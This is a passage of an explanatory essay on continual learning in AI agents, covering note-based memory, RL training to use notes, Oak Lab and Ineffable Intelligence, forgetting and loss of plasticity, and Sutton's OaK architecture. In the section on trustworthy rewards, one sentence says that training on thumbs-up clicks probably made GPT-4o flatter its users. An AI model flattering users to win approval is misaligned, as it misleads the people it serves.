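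Asawa and colleagues designed their tasks so that the history would contain something worth learning. The SWE-Bench Pro repairs, however, were meant to stand alone, which may be why a million-token window hurt performance there. Long histories probably help when later tasks share a pattern with earlier ones, and otherwise get in the way.

Newer models make better use of notes. PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026) summarises results on the same database task from Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.655 without notes and 0.838 with them, which is 53% of the possible improvement if the maximum score is 1.

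Anthropic also had models play the video game *Pokémon Red*. According to *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), the old Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 notes in 10,000 steps and won one badge, while Fable 5 kept nine notes and won four. Fable 5 is a much stronger model, so its short notes can't fully explain the better result. In another case, a wrong note about a building's position sent the agent into the same trap again and again. To fix such errors, Anthropic has the agent reread its logs when it is idle and correct its notes. The company calls this dreaming, but unlike the dreaming that Patel proposes, it doesn't change the weights.

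Agents may not need notes if they can search the original records. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, reports that agents searching their complete logs matched or beat specialised memory systems, and that dreaming added nothing for strong models. Kumar's explanation is that an agent writing a note must decide what to leave out before it knows the next question, while an agent searching its logs can decide afterwards. Anthropic got somewhat different results on 25 questions about company documents, where search alone met 53% of the grading criteria and search combined with an organised wiki met 61%. Neither result settles whether agents need notes, and both Anthropic and Hatchery, Kumar's company, have products to sell.

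Retrieval can fail even when the right note exists. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle in Continual-ARC, a test in which puzzles come back later with new inputs. Its harness picked only six memory entries before showing it the task, so the right rule appeared on only 40 of 154 returns. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) describes another agent that loaded its notes on nearly every return but saved almost no effort, because the notes contained only general advice. When the researchers told agents to keep one working program per puzzle, the agents saved 17% to 62% of the effort that memory could have saved.

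An agent with outdated notes can perform worse than one with no notes. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites an experiment in which the facts changed partway through. After the change, an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

### Engram's experiment

An agent can also keep facts in notes and train its weights to use them well. The company Engram tried this in *Learning in a world of notes* (2026). A separate agent using Claude models first wrote notes about a collection of documents. Engram then used GRPO to train a smaller model to answer questions with access to both the notes and the documents. The notes stayed fixed during training. The reward combined accuracy with a penalty for cost. Engram trained the model with LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights.

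The three collections were a synthetic law firm's files, a synthetic office-supplies company's data and Engram's own internal workspace. The law firm's files come to about 100 million tokens. At Llama 3 70B's working memory use per token, holding them in context would take 32 TB, so some form of search or compression is unavoidable.

Given the same notes, trained models were 7 to 20 percentage points more accurate than their untrained versions. They also beat leading commercial models that had those notes. Training cost 5–30% as much as building the notes. A model trained once on the original notes still did better than an untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes, which suggests that the trained model had learned how to search and when to check a source, not just what the notes contained.

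Engram sells systems of this kind, so it has an interest in the result. Its founders aim to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, but the experiment doesn't test this because the facts stayed in the notes. It also used repeated attempts at prepared questions, which a customer's ordinary work doesn't provide. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any methods that change weights, so their benchmark can't confirm Engram's figures. Seq-RL gives some independent support for the broader idea that RL can teach a model to use stored experience better.

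### Can notes replace changes to the weights?

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions or stated goals, are strong evidence that agents can learn a lot while their weights stay fixed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games in the standard test. Zeng, Wang and colleagues raised this to 95.35% with a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened and uses it to plan (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% with its own harness. Developers can study the public games while they build a harness, so results on hidden games are more informative. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden games with a standard harness that lets it carry notes forward.

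Bedi (2026) ran a test similar to Patel's saxophone example. GPT-5.6 played the public games and took notes. A smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then used those notes to score 96.42, so it could evidently learn from them. But both models played the same games, with rules that can be written in words or a short program, so the test did not cover the hard-to-describe skills for which Patel's comparison is strongest.

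Changing a model's weights can help even with lessons that can be put into words, as Dong, Ye and colleagues showed in their puzzle experiments. Skills learned this way take up no context, and the agent can use them without finding the right file. But the model must first be trained on examples and tested, and the training may damage older abilities.

Fixed weights don't fully protect those abilities either. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* found that when developers gave agents more tools, skill files and helper agents without changing the model, the agents could get worse at tasks they had previously solved.

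A direct comparison would give one model several months of the same work and then test four copies on new tasks. The first would still have the whole history in context, the second would have only notes, the third only retrained weights, and the fourth none of these. If their scores are $V$, $N$, $W$ and $Z$, the share of the learning that the notes preserve is

$$\frac{N - Z}{V - Z}$$

Suppose the copy with the full history scores 80 and the one with nothing scores 40. If the copy with notes scores 76, the notes preserve 90% of the 40-point gain and there is little reason to retrain. If it scores 50 while the retrained copy scores 75, retraining captured something the notes left out. The tasks would need to include skills that are hard to describe and facts that change midway, and the comparison would need to account for the resources used to write notes and to train. Asawa and colleagues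 already compare full context, notes and no memory, so the main thing left to add is the retrained copy.

If the copy with the full history still scored far below a skilled person after months of work, better notes wouldn't help much, and neither would copying the session's lessons into the weights, because the model wouldn't have learned enough during the session.

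## Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence: learning from experience alone

The agents in the no-reset experiments all started as language models trained on human text, regardless of where they stored their later experience. David Silver and Richard Sutton, whose 2025 paper called for an era of experience, have each founded a lab to try another approach. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence aims to build a learner that needs no human data. Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with his former student Khurram Javed, aims to build agents that never stop learning.

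### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026. In April, his London company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed investment ever, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind, InstaDeep*. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor, also backed the company and offers it access to the country's largest AI supercomputers.

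Silver argues in a post by NVIDIA that researchers have largely solved the "easier problem" of building systems that know what humans already know. The "harder problem" is to build systems that discover new knowledge. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, explains why some researchers want to leave out all human knowledge. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that expert commentators thought was a mistake. Human raters would probably have marked it down, but it proved to be a key to winning the game.

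This is a strong argument against rewards based on human opinion, but RLVR doesn't use such rewards. A program that checks only who won would have rewarded the move. AlphaGo also trained on records of human games before it played against itself, so the move shows that RL can go beyond human data but doesn't show that a system must start without it. AlphaZero, which started without human data, is better evidence, though only for games.

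NVIDIA and Ineffable are working together on a training pipeline. RL creates its data as it runs, so the system has to act, observe, score and update in a tight loop, which strains memory and the connections between chips. Ineffable has also chosen Google Cloud for its computing infrastructure, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. In September Ineffable still had no product, as Constantin (2026) notes in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, and planned to have agents learn by acting in simulated worlds. These announcements include no learning algorithm or experimental result. Simulated worlds can be reset, so the plan is closer to practice in a sandbox than to learning from live users.

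### Oak Lab

Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found modern RL. In July 2026, he and Javed left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies to start Oak Lab. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and says it needs "fundamentally new ideas". In November, Javed announced an investment of undisclosed size in Oak Lab, led by three venture capital firms, including Sequoia Capital (Nichols, 2026, *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*).

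Oak Lab's first research post is about a learning algorithm called NetworkIDBD (The Next Web, *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, 2026). Sutton also co-authored a paper on RL from a continuous stream of data, presented at a leading machine-learning conference in July (Amii, 2026).

The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Its algorithms learn from each moment without storing or replaying data, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Javed says that the 20-watt goal is impossible with current technology, because just holding a trillion weights in memory would probably take more power than that. Sutton expects better hardware to make it possible. If efficiency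 doubles every 18 months, it improves about tenfold in five years and a hundredfold in ten, so an agent that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 in ten years. Javed believes that the right algorithm could already run on less than 2,000 watts, but Oak Lab has announced no such agent.

The two laboratories disagree with current practice in different ways. Sutton and Javed object that a language model's weights stop changing once people start to use it. Sutton sees nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and Javed accepts any amount of pretraining. Both are also much more sceptical of simulation than Ineffable seems to be. Sutton calls any simulation of the world "microscopic" and synthetic data a big mistake.

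### The big world hypothesis

This scepticism comes from what Javed and Sutton call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it. One reason is that the world contains other agents, and two equally large minds can't fully model each other, let alone everything else. So an agent has to rely on approximations, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world it is in.

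A small example shows how this leads to continual learning. Suppose an agent can store only one number, its estimate of how long a delivery takes. It makes 100 deliveries in a city where each takes 10 minutes, then 100 in a city where each takes 30, and keeps alternating. The best fixed estimate, 20 minutes, is always wrong by 10, so its average squared error is 100. Another agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new delivery time. It is wrong by almost 20 minutes just after each change of city, but by only about 2 minutes after 22 deliveries. Its average squared error is about 21.

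An agent that could store two numbers and recognise the city would do better than both, and it could stop learning. The case for continual learning therefore depends on the agent being too small for its task. Language models can store far more than this agent, and they can read a description of the city they are in. The hypothesis is plausible for the world as a whole, but an assistant that handles refunds needs to model only a small part of it.

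In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model the agent as a program running inside a larger computation that serves as its environment. However large the agent grows, it is always smaller than its world, so the researchers don't need to choose an arbitrary size limit. They give it the goal of behaving in ways that become more complex but remain predictable from its past, and prove that its capacity limits how well it can do this. An agent with this goal does worse if it stops learning. This gives the hypothesis a clean mathematical form, but few practical tasks have such a goal.

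Sutton's most persuasive example is about other people. When he spoke to investors, he cared what they were thinking, but he says he could not have learned this from any synthetic data.

One interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that companies had trained self-driving cars mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that teams of engineers must have repeatedly compared the simulation with real roads and fixed it. He would have the agent learn its own simulator so that it could correct the errors itself. He thus concedes that simulation works when people maintain it. The remaining question is how many tasks are valuable enough to justify the cost of a good simulator. If AI could cheaply write faithful copies of software, his argument would be weakened more for office work than for robots.

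### Should a deployed agent ever stop learning?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, apply the hypothesis to systems already in use. They adopt a definition from earlier work, under which a problem calls for continual RL if the best agents for it never stop learning. Checkers doesn't call for continual RL, because a program that has provably solved the game has nothing left to learn.

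They argue that an agent should keep learning wherever it lacks the capacity and resources to reach the best policy but still receives a trustworthy reward. They call this measurable deployment. Their clearest example is the ride company Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers with riders using RL that updated itself from live results. Each match moves a driver across the city and so changes which matches are possible next. Demand also shifts with time of day and season, a concert can create a situation that wasn't in the training data, and the company's goals may change.

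Lyft's system let drivers complete millions of additional rides a year and added more than $30 million in annual revenue. The company tested it by alternating between policies, much as the cooling researchers alternated between controllers. Behdin and colleagues also cite Cursor's Tab model, which repeated its cycle of deployment and data collection every 1.5 to 2 hours.

These cases show that learning from live results can help, but they don't isolate the benefit of continuing to learn indefinitely. Tab's published gains come from comparing a model trained on live feedback with its predecessor, so they would be the same if Cursor had then frozen the new model for a year. To measure the benefit of further learning, Cursor would have to keep serving a frozen copy to some users and see how quickly it fell behind the updated model. Behdin and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on a simulated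 pendulum with a joint that gradually rusts. The fixed policy failed as friction built up, while the agent that kept learning maintained its performance.

A company could also retrain a fixed model whenever its performance drops. Behdin and colleagues accept this as a form of continual learning if the system triggers the retraining itself. They prefer an agent that decides when and how to update, because people may notice a problem late. But people can also catch faults that automatic updates would make worse, as Cursor's engineers did with Composer's needless questions. Behdin and colleagues respond to such safety concerns by arguing that a frozen policy can become unsafe as the world changes, and they recommend constant monitoring with a fallback policy ready.

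They require a trustworthy reward, which rules out more systems than they suggest. They list click-through and acceptance rates as reliable feedback that companies waste, but training on thumbs-up clicks probably helped make GPT-4o flatter its users. If an assistant's users seldom report the outcome, learning more often could make it worse.

### Forgetting old skills and losing the ability to learn

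Even with a perfect reward, an ordinary neural network has trouble learning indefinitely. It can lose old skills when training on new examples overwrites the weights that supported them, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Its ability to learn anything new can also decline, which is called loss of plasticity. Either problem can occur without the other.

Forgetting happens because skills share weights. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 0$. It correctly predicts 2 for the old input (1, 0). A new input, (1, 1), should give 4, but the model predicts 2, so the error is 2. Each weight then changes by its step size times the error times its input.

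| Step sizes | New weights | Prediction for the new input | Prediction for the old input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both | 3 and 1 | 4 | 3 (should be 2) |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 2.1 and 1.9 | 4 | 2.1 (should be 2) |

Both updates fit the new example perfectly, but the second does little damage to the old skill because the shared weight barely moves. Sutton proposes giving every weight its own step size in this way and having the network learn these sizes. Most weights in a large network would then have tiny step sizes. Cursor instead averages over so many users that no single example moves the weights far. Javed points out that this doesn't help someone who wants to teach a personal copy something specific without, as he puts it, fighting 100,000 other people.

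Sutton's 1992 algorithm, IDBD, learns step sizes for simple models. It raises a weight's step size when corrections to that weight keep going in the same direction and lowers it when they alternate. IDBD has a sensitive setting that controls how quickly the step sizes change. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) found that changing the scale of the numbers to be learned shifted the best value of this setting by five orders of magnitude but didn't change the best setting for ordinary training. With NetworkIDBD, Oak Lab is trying to extend the method to neural networks. The Next Web reports that in the lab's tests, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern in noisy data where ordinary training learned the noise.

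Javed doesn't think developers can apply these algorithms to an existing language model. The step sizes have to develop together with the knowledge, so a developer would have to train a new model from scratch. He also expects results to get worse before they get better, which he thinks will deter large companies with products to maintain.

### Continual backpropagation

Separate step sizes don't restore plasticity. A new network starts with random weights, so its units (the small calculators that make up each layer) respond to different things. Training adapts this variety to the current task. After many tasks, a large share of the units may be inactive or nearly identical, so the network has little variety left to adapt to new ones.

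Continual backpropagation keeps adding variety. Backpropagation, the standard training method, works out how each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it. The new method adds a few steps:

1. The network learns from an example by ordinary backpropagation.
2. The algorithm updates a usefulness score for every unit.
3. It exempts recently created units, which haven't had time to become useful.
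4. It picks a tiny fraction of the remaining units, those with the lowest scores, and gives them new random incoming weights.
5. It sets their outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacements don't disturb the network's predictions at first.

If $h_i$ is the output of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is its outgoing weight to unit $k$, the score is a running average:

$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

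A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3 to its average. A unit that always outputs zero contributes nothing, so its score falls toward zero and the algorithm eventually replaces it. With 1,000 eligible units and a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per step, the algorithm replaces one unit every 100 steps. Sutton describes this as generate and test, since the algorithm generates new units with random weights and uses backpropagation to test which are worth keeping.

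The method doesn't prevent forgetting. A unit that matters only for a skill the agent hasn't used for months would score low and might be replaced, and the agent would then lose part of that skill.

Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published the main experiments in *Nature* in 2024. In one, a network learned a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photographs apart. With ordinary backpropagation, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about as accurate as a network with no hidden layers. Continual backpropagation preserved the network's ability to learn. The researchers found similar declines in RL with simulated walking robots. These networks were tiny compared with language models, and the tasks changed abruptly.

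Lewandowski and colleagues later measured how much agents gained from continuing to learn, compared with copies that stopped. Deep nonlinear networks, which include language models, had difficulty sustaining the gain. Deep linear networks sustained larger gains as they grew, but they can represent only straight-line relationships, so they aren't a practical replacement.

*Forager* (Tang, Xiong et al., 2026) introduces a test world that takes little compute to run and in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Agents lost plasticity there too. The proposed remedies helped, but giving agents a better internal summary of what they had observed helped most. This suggests that some apparent changes in the world are gaps in the agent's information, which memory can fill without repairing the weights. Current agents still showed clear limits in a version with an endless supply of new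 tasks.

The evidence on language models is thinner. The models that Kleine Buening's and Tan's groups trained showed little forgetting, but the runs were too short to show whether a model can absorb thousands of different lessons. Composer has gone through many more updates, but Cursor's published figures cover its gains and don't show whether it still learns as easily as at the start. In July 2026, researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute took up the question of how to train language models that can continue to learn.

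### The OaK architecture

An agent that could keep learning would still need to decide what to learn. Sutton's answer is the OaK (options and knowledge) architecture. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every part of the agent learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating abstractions through a five-step process.

For example, a robot that has to fetch parcels from the lobby of a block of flats might notice that open lift doors often come before success, and make "the lift doors are open" a feature. It then sets itself the subproblem of getting the doors to open. By practising, it learns an option, which is a skill of many steps with a rule for when to stop. In this case, it drives to the lift, presses the button and waits until the doors open. Further practice might extend the option to cover the whole ride down. Next, the robot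 learns a model of the option, which predicts where it will end up and how much reward it will gain or lose on the way. Finally, it plans by comparing options.

If $r(s,o)$ is the reward the model predicts while the robot carries out option $o$ from situation $s$, $p(s' \mid s,o)$ is the chance of ending in situation $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the value of being there, the option is worth

$$q(s,o) = r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,o)\,V(s')$$

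Suppose the robot loses 1 point each minute and the trip ends when it reaches the lobby. The stairs take six minutes, so they are worth −6. The lift takes three minutes when it works, but 20% of the time it is out of order, and the robot waits three minutes before taking the stairs. The lift is therefore worth −3 + 0.2 × (−6) = −4.2, and the robot takes it. If the lift starts failing 60% of the time, updating the model lowers the lift's value to −6.6, and the robot switches to the stairs without having to relearn how to climb them.

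| Step | In the example | What works so far |
|---|---|---|
| Create a feature | The lift doors are open | Random generate and test in small networks. No reliable way to find useful abstractions in a rich world |
| Pose a subproblem | Get the doors to open | No general method for choosing which of many features deserve one |
| Learn an option | Drive, press, wait | Ordinary RL, given enough attempts |
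| Learn a model of the option | Three minutes, 80% success | Prediction over fixed, short periods. No method for keeping models of many self-made skills accurate |
| Plan with the model | Lift or stairs | Planning with known rules or models of single moves. No convincing case with abstractions the agent found itself |

Sutton overstates the case when he says that, with perhaps an odd exception, nobody in the field has yet had a system learn a model and then plan with it. MuZero, which Silver helped build, mastered several games by learning a model and searching with it, without being told the rules. BCOOLER chose its settings using learned predictions of what the plant would do next. Javed's narrower claim, that no system learns a model and plans with it using abstractions it discovered itself, holds up better, because MuZero and BCOOLER both predicted over steps that their designers had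 fixed.

The plan also depends on continual deep learning, since a network that forgets can't keep its skills and models accurate. Continual deep learning is the second of 12 steps in the Alberta Plan, a research programme that Sutton and colleagues set out in 2022. Sutton considers it almost the most important step because it makes the rest possible. He says they have "a vision and inklings" of how to carry out the steps, so OaK is best seen as a research programme with a few tested parts.

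### The reply from those who build on language models

Prior knowledge makes exploration feasible. Suppose a task takes 20 correct actions in a row, with 100 possible actions at each step. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in $10^{40}$ attempts, so in practice it never receives a reward to learn from. Yao's early text-adventure agent had a similar problem. A language model that picks a correct action 80% of the time succeeds in $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%, of attempts, which is often enough for RL to start.

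AlphaZero avoided this problem by playing against itself. Most games produce a winner however badly both sides play, so there is almost always something to learn. An agent learning to handle refund requests may fail every time and get no reward to learn from. Silver's plan needs simulated worlds that reward small early successes, and people would have to design those worlds or find a way to generate them automatically. Either way, the design would reintroduce some human knowledge.

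Training on human data also hasn't limited language models in the way its critics expected. Models trained with RLVR have solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is strong evidence that a system trained on human text can discover something new. In June 2026, according to The Decoder, Sutton argued that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can imitate but can't evaluate its own outputs. In the mathematics work, the proof checker supplied that evaluation.

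Sutton answers that mathematics and Go are special because the system knows exactly what each move will do. An agent handling a store's refunds or controlling a worn motor doesn't know this in advance and has to learn it. The mathematical results don't show how well language models can do that. The ARC-AGI-3 results are more relevant because models had to work out the rules. Those results favour the language models, although each game is small and its rules stay the same.

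The last dispute is whether context can replace weight updates. Behdin and colleagues accept that a model adapting in context could count as a continual learner, but consider it open whether a finite context leaves enough room for exploration and credit assignment. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. Like Patel's saxophone comparison, the example is stronger for physical skills than for office work.

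### What would settle the dispute

The strongest evidence for Ineffable's approach would be an agent that never trained on human data and made a discovery that held up outside its simulator, such as a material or drug that worked in a laboratory. Beating people at another game would add little to what AlphaZero already showed. The case for language models would be stronger if such agents kept failing outside simulation while RLVR systems made discoveries in fields without proof checkers.

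Oak Lab's claims would need a longer test. Researchers could give an agent a year of changing work in a single stream, with no resets and no stored data to replay. Each month they would retest its old skills and compare how quickly it and a fresh copy learned the same new task. If the agent kept its old skills and learned at least as fast as the fresh copy, it would have overcome both forgetting and loss of plasticity. To show that this was useful, the agent would also have to beat a frozen language model with good notes, and a model retrained every month, at the same total cost. If the frozen model did as well as the agent all year, continual learning would matter mainly for robots and other machines that wear out.

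Choosing the work for that year would be difficult. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) criticise existing tests for changing in unnatural ways and being too small to represent a big world. Behdin and colleagues want a simulator in which a larger agent always does better, so that no agent can learn everything and stop. But if Sutton is right that every simulation is microscopic, even a very good simulator couldn't confirm his hypothesis, and a convincing test would have to take place in real use.
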